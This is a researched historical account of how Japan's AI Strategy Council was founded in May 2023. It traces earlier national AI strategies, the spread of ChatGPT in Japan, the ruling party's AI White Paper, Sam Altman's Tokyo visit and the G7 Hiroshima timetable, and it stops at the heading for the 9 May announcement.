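# The Founding of Japan's AI Strategy Council in May 2023

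## Japan's AI policy before the council and the arrival of ChatGPT

Japan's AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) was a panel of eight outside experts that advised the government on artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it on 9 May 2023 at a meeting with young AI entrepreneurs, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired its first meeting two days later. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than six months earlier.

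### Bodies and strategies

Japan already had an expert panel on AI, a national AI strategy and a committee of ministers to approve it. Two offices with confusingly similar names supported this work. The Cabinet Office has ministry rank and coordinates policy across the other ministries, and its secretariat for science, technology and innovation did the staff work on AI. The Prime Minister's Office is where the prime minister and his closest aides work. The new council first met there, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), although the Cabinet Office served as its secretariat.

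The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council was at the top of Japan's AI policy structure, and its membership was in effect the whole cabinet. According to *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, a one-page chart from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Chief Cabinet Secretary, the government's main spokesman and coordinator, chaired the council, with the minister for science and technology policy as deputy. Five more ministers, including those for digital affairs and intellectual property, were vice-chairs, and all the other ministers were members. The council shares its name with the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's yearly plan for science, technology and innovation. The Cabinet Office compiles the plan and the cabinet adopts it each June, as the consultancy AKKODiS notes in *日本の科学技術・イノベーション戦略* (2023).

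The AI Strategy Implementation Council, which Matsuo's council replaced, worked under the ministers. It was chaired by Yuichiro Anzai, a former president of Keio University who headed the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. The chart lists only two other members, a Keio professor and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratories.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2025) credits Anzai's panel with the first national plan, AI Strategy 2019, published in June 2019. A separate group chaired by Kitano, the New AI Strategy Study Council, prepared AI Strategy 2022. Minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office show that officials from nine ministries and agencies attended and that Cabinet Office staff served as the secretariat. The ministers had the final say. The April 2022 draft, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), is headed as a Promotion Council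 decision.

Accounts differ on how often the government revised the strategy. In *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) counts two revisions, for 2021 and 2022, whereas CSIS lists only the 2019 and 2022 editions. The Cabinet Office's draft of the 2022 strategy, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, explains most of the difference. In June 2021 officials carried out a "follow-up" to the 2019 strategy and added a fifth goal to the original four, on coping with pandemics and large disasters, but they set concrete targets for it only in the 2022 edition. The 2021 revision therefore looks like an amendment, while the 2022 one looks like a new strategy, so describing the strategy as renewed every year seems to overstate the pace.

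The 2022 edition offered little on large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that underlie ChatGPT. Its official summary, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022), mentions them once, alongside Japanese-language datasets, among the measures for improving data. The summary reports that 154 of the 171 measures due by the end of fiscal 2020 were on schedule, but concedes that people could not yet fully feel the effects. It also urges companies not to assume that only engineers can understand AI, and argues that they can use existing AI and set themselves apart in other ways, without developing everything themselves. That was sensible advice for a manufacturer in 2022. Thirteen months later, the same office's issues paper for the new council's first meeting, *AIを巡る主な論点*, asked whether Japan had fallen behind in developing AI.

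The government did not plan an "AI Strategy 2023". AI was to get one chapter in the Integrated Innovation Strategy, so the next fixed date for AI policy was that plan's adoption in June. The draft eventually covered generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* reports that the draft promised support for domestic development and measures on copyright infringement and the disclosure of confidential information. The 2022 strategy stayed in force. On 26 May, Matsuo's AI Strategy Council issued its first paper, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), in which it kept the existing strategy and principles and discussed only what generative AI had added.

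### Guidelines instead of legislation

From 2019 Japan governed AI mainly through soft law, meaning non-binding guidance and standards, and passed no binding legislation specifically for AI. In March 2019 the Cabinet Office published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, whose seven principles cover matters such as privacy, security and fair competition. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, followed in August with guidelines on using AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added guidelines on governance, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes this approach as promoting voluntary efforts by businesses, and finds the same emphasis in the council's May 2023 paper.

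The European Commission, by contrast, proposed a bill in April 2021 that sorted AI systems into four classes of risk and set fines of up to 30 million euros. Cabinet Office staff listed the bill in their 2022 summary as a development abroad. Their own proposals were for research on explainable AI, better quality guidelines for machine learning and more government use of AI.

General legislation still applied, and in one respect it favoured developers. JST explains that Japanese copyright law in principle allows them to collect and copy protected works as training data without the owner's permission.

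The guidelines were written for companies and not for the public, a narrower fault that became visible only with ChatGPT. According to the AI Strategy Council, the communications ministry's guidelines were for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their business, and METI's were for companies that develop and operate AI systems. Neither group included people who used a foreign chatbot at home, such as a pupil writing an essay. Experts had foreseen much of the trouble before the guidelines were written. Their discussions on the 2019 principles covered plausible falsehoods, voice-cloning fraud and the gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot.

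### ChatGPT's spread in Japan

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its use in Japan grew sharply in February 2023. *Persona of ChatGPT users! Exploring the actual usage based on behavioral data*, by the web-analytics company VALUES, tracked visits to the chat page and found about four times as many users in February as in November. The baseline is weak, since ChatGPT was available for only one day of November. VALUES attributes the increase to the release of a paid version on 9 February, an update to the free version on 13 February and growing media coverage. By March, users were visiting about twice as often as in December and staying about twice as long. About 70% of users were men, and about half of all users were in their twenties and thirties.

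In a Line Research survey of 1,056 people on 6 March, 4.8% had used ChatGPT and around 70% had never heard of it, according to Nippon.com's *ChatGPT Hype Slow to Reach Japan*. Attention then rose quickly. On 29 March the lawmaker Kazuma Nakatani asked Kishida a question in parliament about pandemic policy that ChatGPT had written, then displayed the chatbot's own answer. Kishida insisted, lightheartedly, that his was better. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT* (2023) describes the exchange and reports Altman's claim, made in Tokyo on 10 April, that ChatGPT had more than a million daily users in Japan. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it equals roughly 1% of the country's population of about 125 million.

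Many people at Japanese companies had tried generative AI, but few relied on it. On 25 April the AI company ExaWizards surveyed 514 people from 274 companies at a seminar on generative AI. According to its *Less than 10% of the respondents used ChatGPT and other generative AIs* (2023), 43.0% had only tried such a tool, 25.9% used one occasionally and 7.2% used one daily. In manufacturing, 2.8% were daily users. Because the respondents had chosen to attend the seminar, the figures for Japanese business as a whole were probably lower. PwC's *生成AIに関する実態調査2023* (2023), a survey of more than 1,000 working people, found that 54% did not know of generative AI. In late May the MM Research Institute polled 13,814 office workers in Japan and the United States. According to The Decoder's *Nearly half of US office workers use ChatGPT*, 7% of the Japanese workers used ChatGPT for work, compared with about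 half of the Americans.

Yet the Nomura Research Institute ranked Japan third in the world by traffic to ChatGPT, as ITmedia reported in *ChatGPTへのアクセス、日本は世界3位* (2023). Traffic is a total, so a populous country can rank high if a minority uses ChatGPT heavily, even when more than nine in ten of its office workers don't use it. A later survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also found that few people used the technology. Only 9.1% of respondents in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. The surge in the spring of 2023 was therefore in attention, together with heavy use by a fairly small group. This helps to explain why the issues paper for the council's first meeting covers both the dangers of AI and whether Japan was using too little of it.

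The best-known early trial was in local government. On 20 April, Yokosuka, a port city south of Tokyo, became the first municipality in the country to open ChatGPT to its employees, giving roughly 4,000 of them access for a month (The Japan Times, 2023). Officials from Suginami City, a Tokyo ward that later sent a delegation, recorded that heavy news coverage began around March and that on 29 March Yokosuka's mayor told the city's digital office to look into the chatbot. The city was able to start the trial 22 days later partly because staff had used a workplace chat tool since spring 2020, during the pandemic, and the digital office only had to connect ChatGPT to it. Staff used ChatGPT to draft bulletins, summarise minutes and check documents for typing errors. Yokosuka adopted the system permanently on 5 June. According to The Japan Times, the trial had improved efficiency and shortened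 working hours.

### Worries in the spring of 2023

Officials' most immediate fear was leaks, because their own staff might cause them. On 10 April the Chief Cabinet Secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that the government would consider using AI to lighten its workload once it had resolved concerns about confidential information, The Asia Business Daily reported. The city of Yokosuka went ahead with a trial of ChatGPT, with safeguards. *Japanese city trials ChatGPT* (Wray, 2023) reports the city's assurance that nobody would reuse what staff typed in for other purposes. National agencies were already subject to the government's common cybersecurity standards, and in May the minister responsible reminded the council that these covered chatbots too. Companies had less guidance. ExaWizards suspected that manufacturers were struggling to settle on a single policy for their head offices, laboratories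 and factories.

In a widely cited privacy case, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March, saying, among other things, that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had no clear legal basis for handling their data. It lifted the ban after OpenAI made changes. Reporters in Tokyo asked Matsuno about the ban on the day of Altman's visit, and he replied only that Japan was aware of other countries' actions.

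The copyright problem came more from Japan's own law, which made it easy to train AI but left users liable for infringement. A person who generates a picture and posts it online infringes copyright if the picture resembles an existing work and derives from it. JST warned that people could infringe unknowingly and in some cases face criminal penalties.

The evidence on ChatGPT in education was partly hearsay. VALUES mentions stories of students who handed in reports written entirely by ChatGPT, and of literary contests swamped with machine-written novels and tanka poems. The Japan Times (2023) reported more reliable evidence from a survey of 4,000 university students between 24 May and 2 June. About 32% had used ChatGPT, and many of them thought it improved their thinking. Neither source shows how much cheating went on. Teachers began the school year in April without guidelines from the education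 ministry, which was still collecting experts' views in May and hoped to have guidelines ready before the summer.

At the council's first meeting, one member reminded ministers that someone had posted AI-generated pictures of the 2022 floods in Shizuoka Prefecture, which then spread on social media. The case shows that the worry about AI-generated false information predated ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's fame led the government to pay attention to it.

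### A yearly budget and a foreign chatbot

Japan had no product comparable to ChatGPT. A chart in the Cabinet Office's issues paper compares language models by their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. The Japanese companies ABEJA and rinna had models with 13 billion and 1.3 billion, respectively.

The government usually responded to such a gap with a state research project, but the budget cycle made that slow. Ministries request money for a project in the summer, and the project starts the following year. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the requests for 2023 had gone in, so ministries would ordinarily have requested money for a response in summer 2023 and begun the project in 2024. One council member warned in May 2023 that a state project planned then would face a completely different situation a year or two into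 development.

METI could partly work around the budget calendar. Its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told the council that the ministry would use the previous year's supplementary budget to expand ABCI, a state-run computing facility for AI, and to support private companies. Work outside government was no faster. The Engineering Academy of Japan started a project on AI strategy in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, and expected to deliver its recommendations in September 2023. 客観日本's *進む科学者集団の AI活用議論 政治家と科学者の対話・共創も* reports that at a meeting with the academy's researchers on 6 June, the ruling-party lawmaker Keitaro Ohno said it would have been better to have this discussion before ChatGPT came out.

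## The ruling party's AI White Paper

Lawmakers in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) moved faster than the ministries. On 3 February 2023 they set up a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI, chaired by Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house. The team drafted the AI White Paper, which called for a new national AI strategy, in just under eight weeks. The White Paper was a party document and did not bind the government.

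### How party proposals reach the government

Kishida was president of the LDP as well as prime minister, and most of his ministers were LDP lawmakers. Usually, a project team writes a proposal, the party's Policy Research Council approves it as party policy, and the team hands it to a minister or the prime minister. Ministers can then put as much of it as they like into bills, budgets and yearly plans. In April 2026, for instance, the LDP prepared a proposal to spend 1 trillion yen on AI over five years. According to The Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, the proposal's target of training 3,000 experts was due to go into the government's AI plan that summer.

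Taira's team belonged to the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society, which has published yearly proposals since 2010. In the 2023 edition, *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (Digital Nippon 2023), the headquarters counts the Digital Agency among its successes. It proposed the agency in June 2020, parliament passed the legislation in May 2021, and the agency opened that September. But the headquarters also attributes the agency's creation to the pandemic, which had exposed how slowly the state paid out benefits, so the government already had grounds to act when the proposal arrived. Some bills that LDP lawmakers drafted themselves in 2018, 2019 and 2020 never became law, though the headquarters claims that they prepared the way for government legislation passed in 2019 and 2021.

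### Seven hearings and a group of lawyers

The AI team was one of five that the headquarters set up that year, the first time it had worked this way. The others covered disaster response, digital skills, digital security and "web3", the party's term for an internet built on blockchains and digital assets. Taira also chaired the web3 team.

The AI team held seven hearings, which it lists in an annex to the Japanese draft of the White Paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー（案）* (2023).

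| Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
| 22 February | Regulation | An industry association for AI contract review; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | AI's progress and problems; risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
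| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

The first hearing took place six days before OpenAI released the paid version of ChatGPT and use in Japan began to climb. The sixth session was the first devoted to ChatGPT, and the speaker was Microsoft, OpenAI's commercial partner. The listed speakers include officials, academics, technology companies and a lawyer, but no schoolteachers, artists' groups or trade unions, although the White Paper makes proposals about schools, copyright and retraining.

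Matsuo told the team that AI would probably affect almost all existing white-collar work, and Kitano compared what was happening in AI to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The team put both remarks on the first page of the White Paper. Both men later joined the AI Strategy Council, as did Atsushi Okada, a member of the working group that helped write the paper.

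Four of that group's five members were lawyers: Okada, Sanbe, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu Koyano, who ran its secretariat. The fifth, Takuya Kudo, worked for the consultancy McKinsey. The team says the group played a large part in sorting the issues and drafting the text, which may help explain why a paper about catching up in technology gives so much attention to legislation.

### Draft, approval and delivery

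The draft is dated 30 March 2023 and has a stamp meaning "strictly confidential". But Sanbe's law firm announced the draft's publication in a notice with the same date, Sanbe's *AI White Paper* (2023), and pointed readers to the full text.

The date of the party's approval is less certain. Taira announced on social media that the Policy Research Council had approved the AI and web3 papers together and that both were now LDP policy, but the copy of his post in nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* has no date. The LDP's summary of the web3 paper, *web3ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is in a file dated 6 April and is still marked "draft". The final summary of the AI paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), is no longer marked as a draft, and its file name dates the final version to 13 April. The council probably approved the papers between those two dates, though file names are weak evidence for this.

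Taira's teams delivered the papers to Kishida in person at the Prime Minister's Office on 9 May, according to an LDP news item that nishio reposted. Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council the same day, so the handover came too late to have prompted the decision. Any influence the White Paper had came through its text, public since the end of March, or through contacts such as the first hearing, where Cabinet Office officials had spoken. Those contacts continued on 11 May, the day of the council's first meeting, when the Cabinet Office briefed Taira's team about it.

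### The case for a new strategy

The first of the White Paper's five chapters makes the case that Japan was falling behind and needed a new plan, the government having scheduled none for 2023. The team relied on a handful of figures:

- Japan came 29th of 63 countries in the digital competitiveness ranking that IMD, a Swiss business school, published in September 2022. It came last on some items, including the use of data.
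- Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of those at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, in 2022, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States.
- About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% of American ones, according to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency.
- The United States had announced in January that it would put $2.6 billion (about 340 billion yen) into a platform offering computing power and data for AI. Britain had announced in March that it would spend £900 million (about 145 billion yen) on supercomputers and related work, with a British language model in mind.

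The final summary keeps the ranking and the two spending plans. The conference and adoption figures are in footnotes to the Japanese draft.

These numbers are better evidence of a general lag than of a lag in large language models. CVPR is about images, and the team itself says Japanese companies are competitive in image recognition, including facial recognition. A country can have a low share of research authors and still make strong products, so the 1.5% shows a weakness in research but is little evidence about industry. The team cited a Boston Consulting Group survey to show that Japanese business also trailed China and Europe, but the survey was from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The foreign spending plans were the most relevant evidence, since the performance of foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) depends heavily on computing power and data.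 The team warned that those with the most money, data and people would keep getting stronger, but it didn't say how much Japan should spend.

### A command post for AI policy

The chapter ends by recommending that the government quickly draw up a new basic strategy suited to the new era and review its existing measures. It also recommends that, in doing so, the government designate a command post (司令塔) for AI policy, strengthen its staff, and draw actively on the knowledge of experts and businesses in Japan and abroad. In Japanese policy language, a command post is a single body that directs work across ministries. The party's English version uses the milder term "leadership function".

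The team did not say whether the command post it recommended should be new, who should lead it or what powers it should have over ministries. It also did not explain why the existing council of ministers, which had adopted the earlier AI strategies, could not do the job. The team came closest to describing the AI Strategy Council when it said the command post should consult experts, but it did not explicitly ask for an expert panel.

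In *Digital Nippon 2023*, dated 16 May, the team's parent body, the party's digital policy headquarters, called for a cross-ministry structure for AI and data use. The prime minister would lead it, and the Digital Agency would be its command post. The paper described a secretariat in the Cabinet Office as the command post for AI and intellectual property. By then the AI Strategy Council had already met, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. The party had perhaps won its argument for more central direction, but the arrangement differed from the one its digital policy headquarters preferred.

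### Development, government and business

The second chapter is about building AI in Japan. The experts the team consulted largely agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model in the short term with domestic resources alone. The team therefore recommended building on foreign models first, through applications and partnerships, while still investing in basic capability at home. In the summer of 2023 Akihisa Shiozaki, the team's executive director, explained the party's line on a "Japanese ChatGPT". The headline of the CNET Japan report, in nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, alludes to the giant warship that Japan lost in 1945.

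Most Japanese institutions lacked the computing power to train even a modest rival. The team cited research in which foundation models improved sharply once training had used between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. It proposed a shared national facility, with the state-run ABCI as its example.

The team worried that foreign models contained too little knowledge of Japan. The draft recommended supplying them with more Japanese-language data, and the final summary widened this to data related to Japan. The summary illustrates the problem with a foreign image generator's response to the prompt "Shrines of Japan", though the team's Japanese caption mistranslates "shrines" as "temples".

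In the third chapter, the team asked ministries to start pilot projects at once and get quick results. Its examples were drafting ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, taking minutes, checking application forms and answering the public's questions about regulations. It also wanted a specialist team inside government to help ministries adopt AI. For local government, it proposed looser conditions for special economic zones. These zones had to offer advanced services in about five fields, but the team expected AI projects to concentrate more often on one or two.

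The fourth chapter, on business, is the thinnest. It recommends a rapid study of how foundation models would affect Japanese industries, support for start-ups and retraining, and chief digital officers at larger companies. For small companies, the team's first concern was moving computer systems to the cloud, because the companies could gain little from AI without doing so.

### Legislation for three kinds of risk

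The fifth chapter broke with the government's soft-law approach. The team noted that nobody in government was considering binding rules for AI in general. It recommended that the government study foreign regulation and examine concrete measures, including legislation, in three areas.

The AI White Paper first listed serious violations of human rights, such as criminal uses of AI, the exploitation of children or disabled people, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance of the kind practised by authoritarian states. The national security risks included military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology, and foreign products with hidden spying functions. The white paper also listed interference in democracy, such as foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians and floods of AI-written comments on draft laws.

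The team abandoned the soft-law approach partly for commercial reasons. AI products increasingly crossed borders, the leading foundation models were mostly American and European, and security risks were growing. The team argued that if Japan deliberately kept a framework wholly different from the West's, the risks would eventually outweigh the benefits, and the Japanese AI market could become isolated. On this view, a Japanese company gains little from having no rules at home if it has to meet foreign rules to sell its products abroad.

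In this argument, the team assumed that Europe and the United States were converging, and described them as cooperating on compatible legislation based on shared values. But a year later, in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the team wrote that the European Union was adopting a comprehensive law, while the United States relied on voluntary commitments from developers and on existing legislation. If the two differ that much, Japan cannot decide which of them to follow just by wanting to stay close to the West.

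The departure was also limited, as the team asked for a study and did not draft a bill. In the same chapter, it conceded that legislation alone could not keep up with AI. It wanted guidelines for copyright and for pupils' use of chatbots, and faster procedures for relaxing regulations that held back new businesses. The government at first stayed with soft law, and the next major instrument CSIS lists is a set of voluntary guidelines for business from April 2024.

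In February 2024, working group members Okada, Tonomura and Koyano, with two others, presented the project team with an outline for a "basic law for the promotion of responsible AI". The party then recommended keeping voluntary measures as the basis of policy and adding minimal legal duties for models with extremely large risks. This was narrower than the 2023 proposal in that it singled out one class of models, but it recommended legal duties rather than only requesting a study.

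### The party's claims of influence

On 14 December 2023 the party's digital headquarters wrote in an urgent proposal on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), that the White Paper "and the like" had prompted the government to speed up its work. The phrase "and the like" leaves room for other causes. The proposal listed the AI Strategy Council, the AI Strategy Team of officials and the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7 talks on generative AI) among the results.

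Four months later, the project team made a larger claim. In the English summary of the LDP's second White Paper, *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), it called the 2023 paper "The Big Bang of AI in Japan". In the Japanese text, it wrote that the government had carried out most of the proposals, and it praised its own foresight and the government's speed. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) again lists the council among the policies that grew out of the party's papers, and adds the AI Promotion Act of 2025.

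These are the project team's judgements of its own work, and it cites no government document to support them. In 2024 the team said it had recognised generative AI's importance in the late autumn of 2022, when people first began to talk about ChatGPT. Individual members may well have done so, but the statement is wrong as written because the team did not exist until February 2023.

The result also matched the party's request less closely than the claims suggest. In its 2024 paper, the party gave the title of command post to two teams of officials, the AI Strategy Team and its sister team for international policy, rather than to the expert council. In December 2023 it had complained that the members of both teams were doing the work alongside other jobs, and had asked for full-time staff. The 2025 legislation came closer to the original request. The government's outline of the bill provides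 for an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister, with the power to ask other government bodies for cooperation.

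## From Sam Altman's visit to the first meeting

In the month before the council's first meeting, Kishida put generative AI on the agenda of a summit he was about to host, and his officials formed a working group on ChatGPT. By the end of April, the government was planning the council, more than a week before Kishida announced it.

### Altman in Tokyo

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April 2023. It was Altman's first trip abroad since ChatGPT's release, according to *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023), a Reuters report in Arab News. Seiji Kihara, a deputy chief cabinet secretary who sat in on the meeting, wrote in his newsletter, *せいじ便り* (2023), that global competition over AI was speeding up and Japan had to respond quickly, so Kishida wanted to start by hearing directly from a developer. Kihara was writing for supporters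 in June, after the summit, and stressed that Kishida had taken the lead among G7 leaders in meeting Altman.

The two sides gave similar accounts of the talks. Altman told reporters that they had discussed the technology's benefits and how to reduce its drawbacks. Chief Cabinet Secretary Matsuno said they had exchanged views on AI's technical progress, its merits, and risks such as breaches of privacy and copyright. ANI's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use* (2023), which relays a Kyodo report, adds that Altman said Kishida had shown an interest in the technology. Neither side mentioned a policy decision.

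Altman also raised with Kishida the possibility of opening an office in Japan, and told reporters that OpenAI hoped to make its models better for Japanese language and culture. "We'll be back soon," he said, according to the Taipei Times.

On the same day he met LDP lawmakers at the party's headquarters. The Spanish-language outlet Portal Político reports that he suggested Japan could play a significant part by adopting and using ChatGPT, and that its authorities could help set the global agenda for regulating it. The second suggestion was well timed, since Japan held the G7 presidency and its digital ministers would meet in less than three weeks. It probably suited OpenAI too, because the company had just sent Italy's privacy regulator a list of remedies in the hope of ending the ban there, and Tokyo was a friendlier place to discuss rules.

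The LDP project team finished the summary of its White Paper three days later. The summary's broader request for data about Japan fits Altman's remark about culture, though the change may have had nothing to do with him. The LDP's 2024 White Paper lists Altman among the more than 80 people the team had talked with over the year.

Matsuno's best-known remark of the day, that the government would consider using ChatGPT if it could resolve concerns about privacy and security, came before Altman's meeting with Kishida. Inquirer's *Japan eyes government AI adoption as OpenAI CEO mulls opening office* (2023), an early version of the Reuters report time-stamped 12:57 p.m., and Aaj English TV's *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* both place the remark shortly before the meeting. The later version in Arab News leaves out the timing and puts the remark below Matsuno's account of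 the talks, so a reader could easily take it for an outcome.

Matsuno may well have had Altman in mind, but he was also repeating an existing government position. On the previous Friday, before Altman spoke to Kishida, the digital minister, Taro Kono, had said he hoped AI would contribute greatly to changing how officials work. He added that public offices would find it hard to introduce ChatGPT soon because it produced falsehoods. Kono also wanted the G7 digital ministers to discuss ChatGPT and issue a "united message".

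Portal Político reported more of Matsuno's answer on Italy's temporary ban than Reuters did. In its account, he said that Japan saw both merits and concerns in the technology and would study administrative uses that did not threaten officials' jobs. The two countries' positions are less opposed than they look, because Italy's regulator was enforcing privacy law against a company, while Matsuno was talking about how civil servants might use a product. Still, some people in the Japanese government saw other countries' caution as an opening. *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023) repeats a government source's comment to the Asahi Shimbun that Japan was the tortoise, overtaking hares that regulation had sent to sleep. By mid-May, at least six cabinet ministers had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT.

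### The AI Strategy Team

Ministries began experimenting before they had common rules. The agriculture ministry was testing ChatGPT by 19 April, the first such test in central government, according to The Decoder's *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (2023). The ministry wanted help simplifying its online manuals for subsidy applicants, which it had to revise every year across thousands of web pages. To avoid leaks, it gave the chatbot only public information.

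Three days later, the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the Cabinet Office would form an AI Strategy Team from several ministries. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, the team was to sort out the issues AI raised in government work and decide how the ministries should cooperate. Kishida's special adviser Hideki Murai led the team, which gave the prime minister a direct connection to work that Cabinet Office staff would otherwise have run.

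The team first met on Monday 24 April, from 11:00 to 11:25. The minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office list 17 attendees from the Cabinet Office and the Cabinet Secretariat, the Digital Agency, the national cybersecurity centre, the privacy commission, and the ministries for communications, education and industry. The Foreign Ministry sent nobody, although the G7 was on the agenda. A later list of the team's members does include the head of the ministry's office for the international digital economy.

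In 25 minutes the officials went through three subjects:

- **Precautions for using ChatGPT and similar tools.** They confirmed a policy based on the government's existing security rules, and agreed to have a board of senior officials for digital policy put it into a formal agreement between ministries.
- **Use cases.** They exchanged views on what ministries were already doing with generative AI or planned to do.
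- **Preparation for the G7.** The communications ministry explained how AI would feature at the digital ministers' meeting that weekend.

The policy's main point was that officials would not give sensitive information to generative AI, according to Nikkei Asia's *Japan to Test Drive Generative AI for Streamlining Bureaucracy* (2023). This applied existing government rules, which may be why such a short meeting was enough. The minutes record no discussion of national strategy, computing power or legislation, the main subjects of the LDP's White Paper. They end with a general promise that ministries would keep each other informed.

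The agreement did give the team a practical role, because ministries had to report their use of generative AI to it. The Japanese government's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024), a guide for officials, explains how to report. It also covers why the team wanted to give its consent as well as receive reports, and whether the duty extended to the agencies and contractors that work for ministries. The guide defines generative AI broadly, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and the translation service DeepL but excluding systems that can only output numerical forecasts.

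On 25 April, the day after the team's first meeting, Kishida said Japan supported developing industrial uses for generative AI (Reuters, *Japan supports industrial use of AI*, 2023).

### The G7 timetable

Japan held the G7 presidency and was due to host the leaders of the seven countries and the European Union in Hiroshima, Kishida's home constituency, from 19 to 21 May. On 19 April Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that the summit would discuss ChatGPT and that "international rules need to be created", according to Reuters' *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). He had a month before the summit to work out what sort of rules Japan wanted.

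The digital ministers met first, in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. Kono chaired the meeting with Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, and Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister. The Japan Times (2023) had reported on 19 April that a draft of the ministers' communiqué called for faster research into generative AI, and that the leaders would probably mention the subject in their own statement.

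Japan did not get everything it wanted. In mid-April the Yomiuri Shimbun obtained drafts in which the G7 countries aimed for consistent AI rules. The European side resisted strongly, apparently fearing that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would hold back its own stricter rules. It also wanted to describe talks between governments on AI rules as a long-term goal. According to the Yomiuri's account, carried by Asia News Network (2023), Japan proposed the compromise, "interoperability", meaning countries could keep different rules as long as those rules worked together. The ministers also dropped a phrase about evaluating AI models by common standards.

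The meeting's best-known result was a set of five principles. KrASIA's *G-7 ministers agree to five principles for assessing AI risks*, a Nikkei Asia report, lists them as the rule of law, due process, making use of opportunities for innovation, democracy and respect for human rights. The headline overstates their connection with AI, since the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) includes them, without numbering them, in a single sentence about governing new digital technologies in general. On AI specifically, the ministers reaffirmed principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019.

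The declaration's paragraph on generative AI mattered more for later events. In it, the ministers planned to "convene future G7 discussions" on the technology but did not yet create a forum for them. They suggested discussing governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The summary from Japan's communications ministry, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), adds that the talks would take place "as soon as possible", a phrase that does not appear in that paragraph of the declaration.

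Kishida used the name "Hiroshima AI Process" in public on 15 May, four days after the council first met. In their summit statement, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quotes, the leaders told ministers to establish the process through a G7 working group. They kept the five topics from the ministers' earlier plan almost word for word, along with its two partner organisations, the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. The ministers had seen a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term", but the leaders wanted it done "immediately", with results by the end of the year.

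Officials held their first working-level meeting on 30 May, according to *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (Komiya, 2023). In December the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which includes guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI systems. In *Hiroshima AI Process*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls it the first international framework of its kind.

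The council therefore came before the Hiroshima AI Process and cannot have grown out of it, but the summit may have influenced its creation. Kishida was about to ask six other governments to discuss rules for generative AI, while his own national strategy barely mentioned the technology. A new panel that met eight days before the summit let him show that Japan was addressing it. The timing suggests that the government wanted this, but does not prove it.

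### The announcement on 9 May

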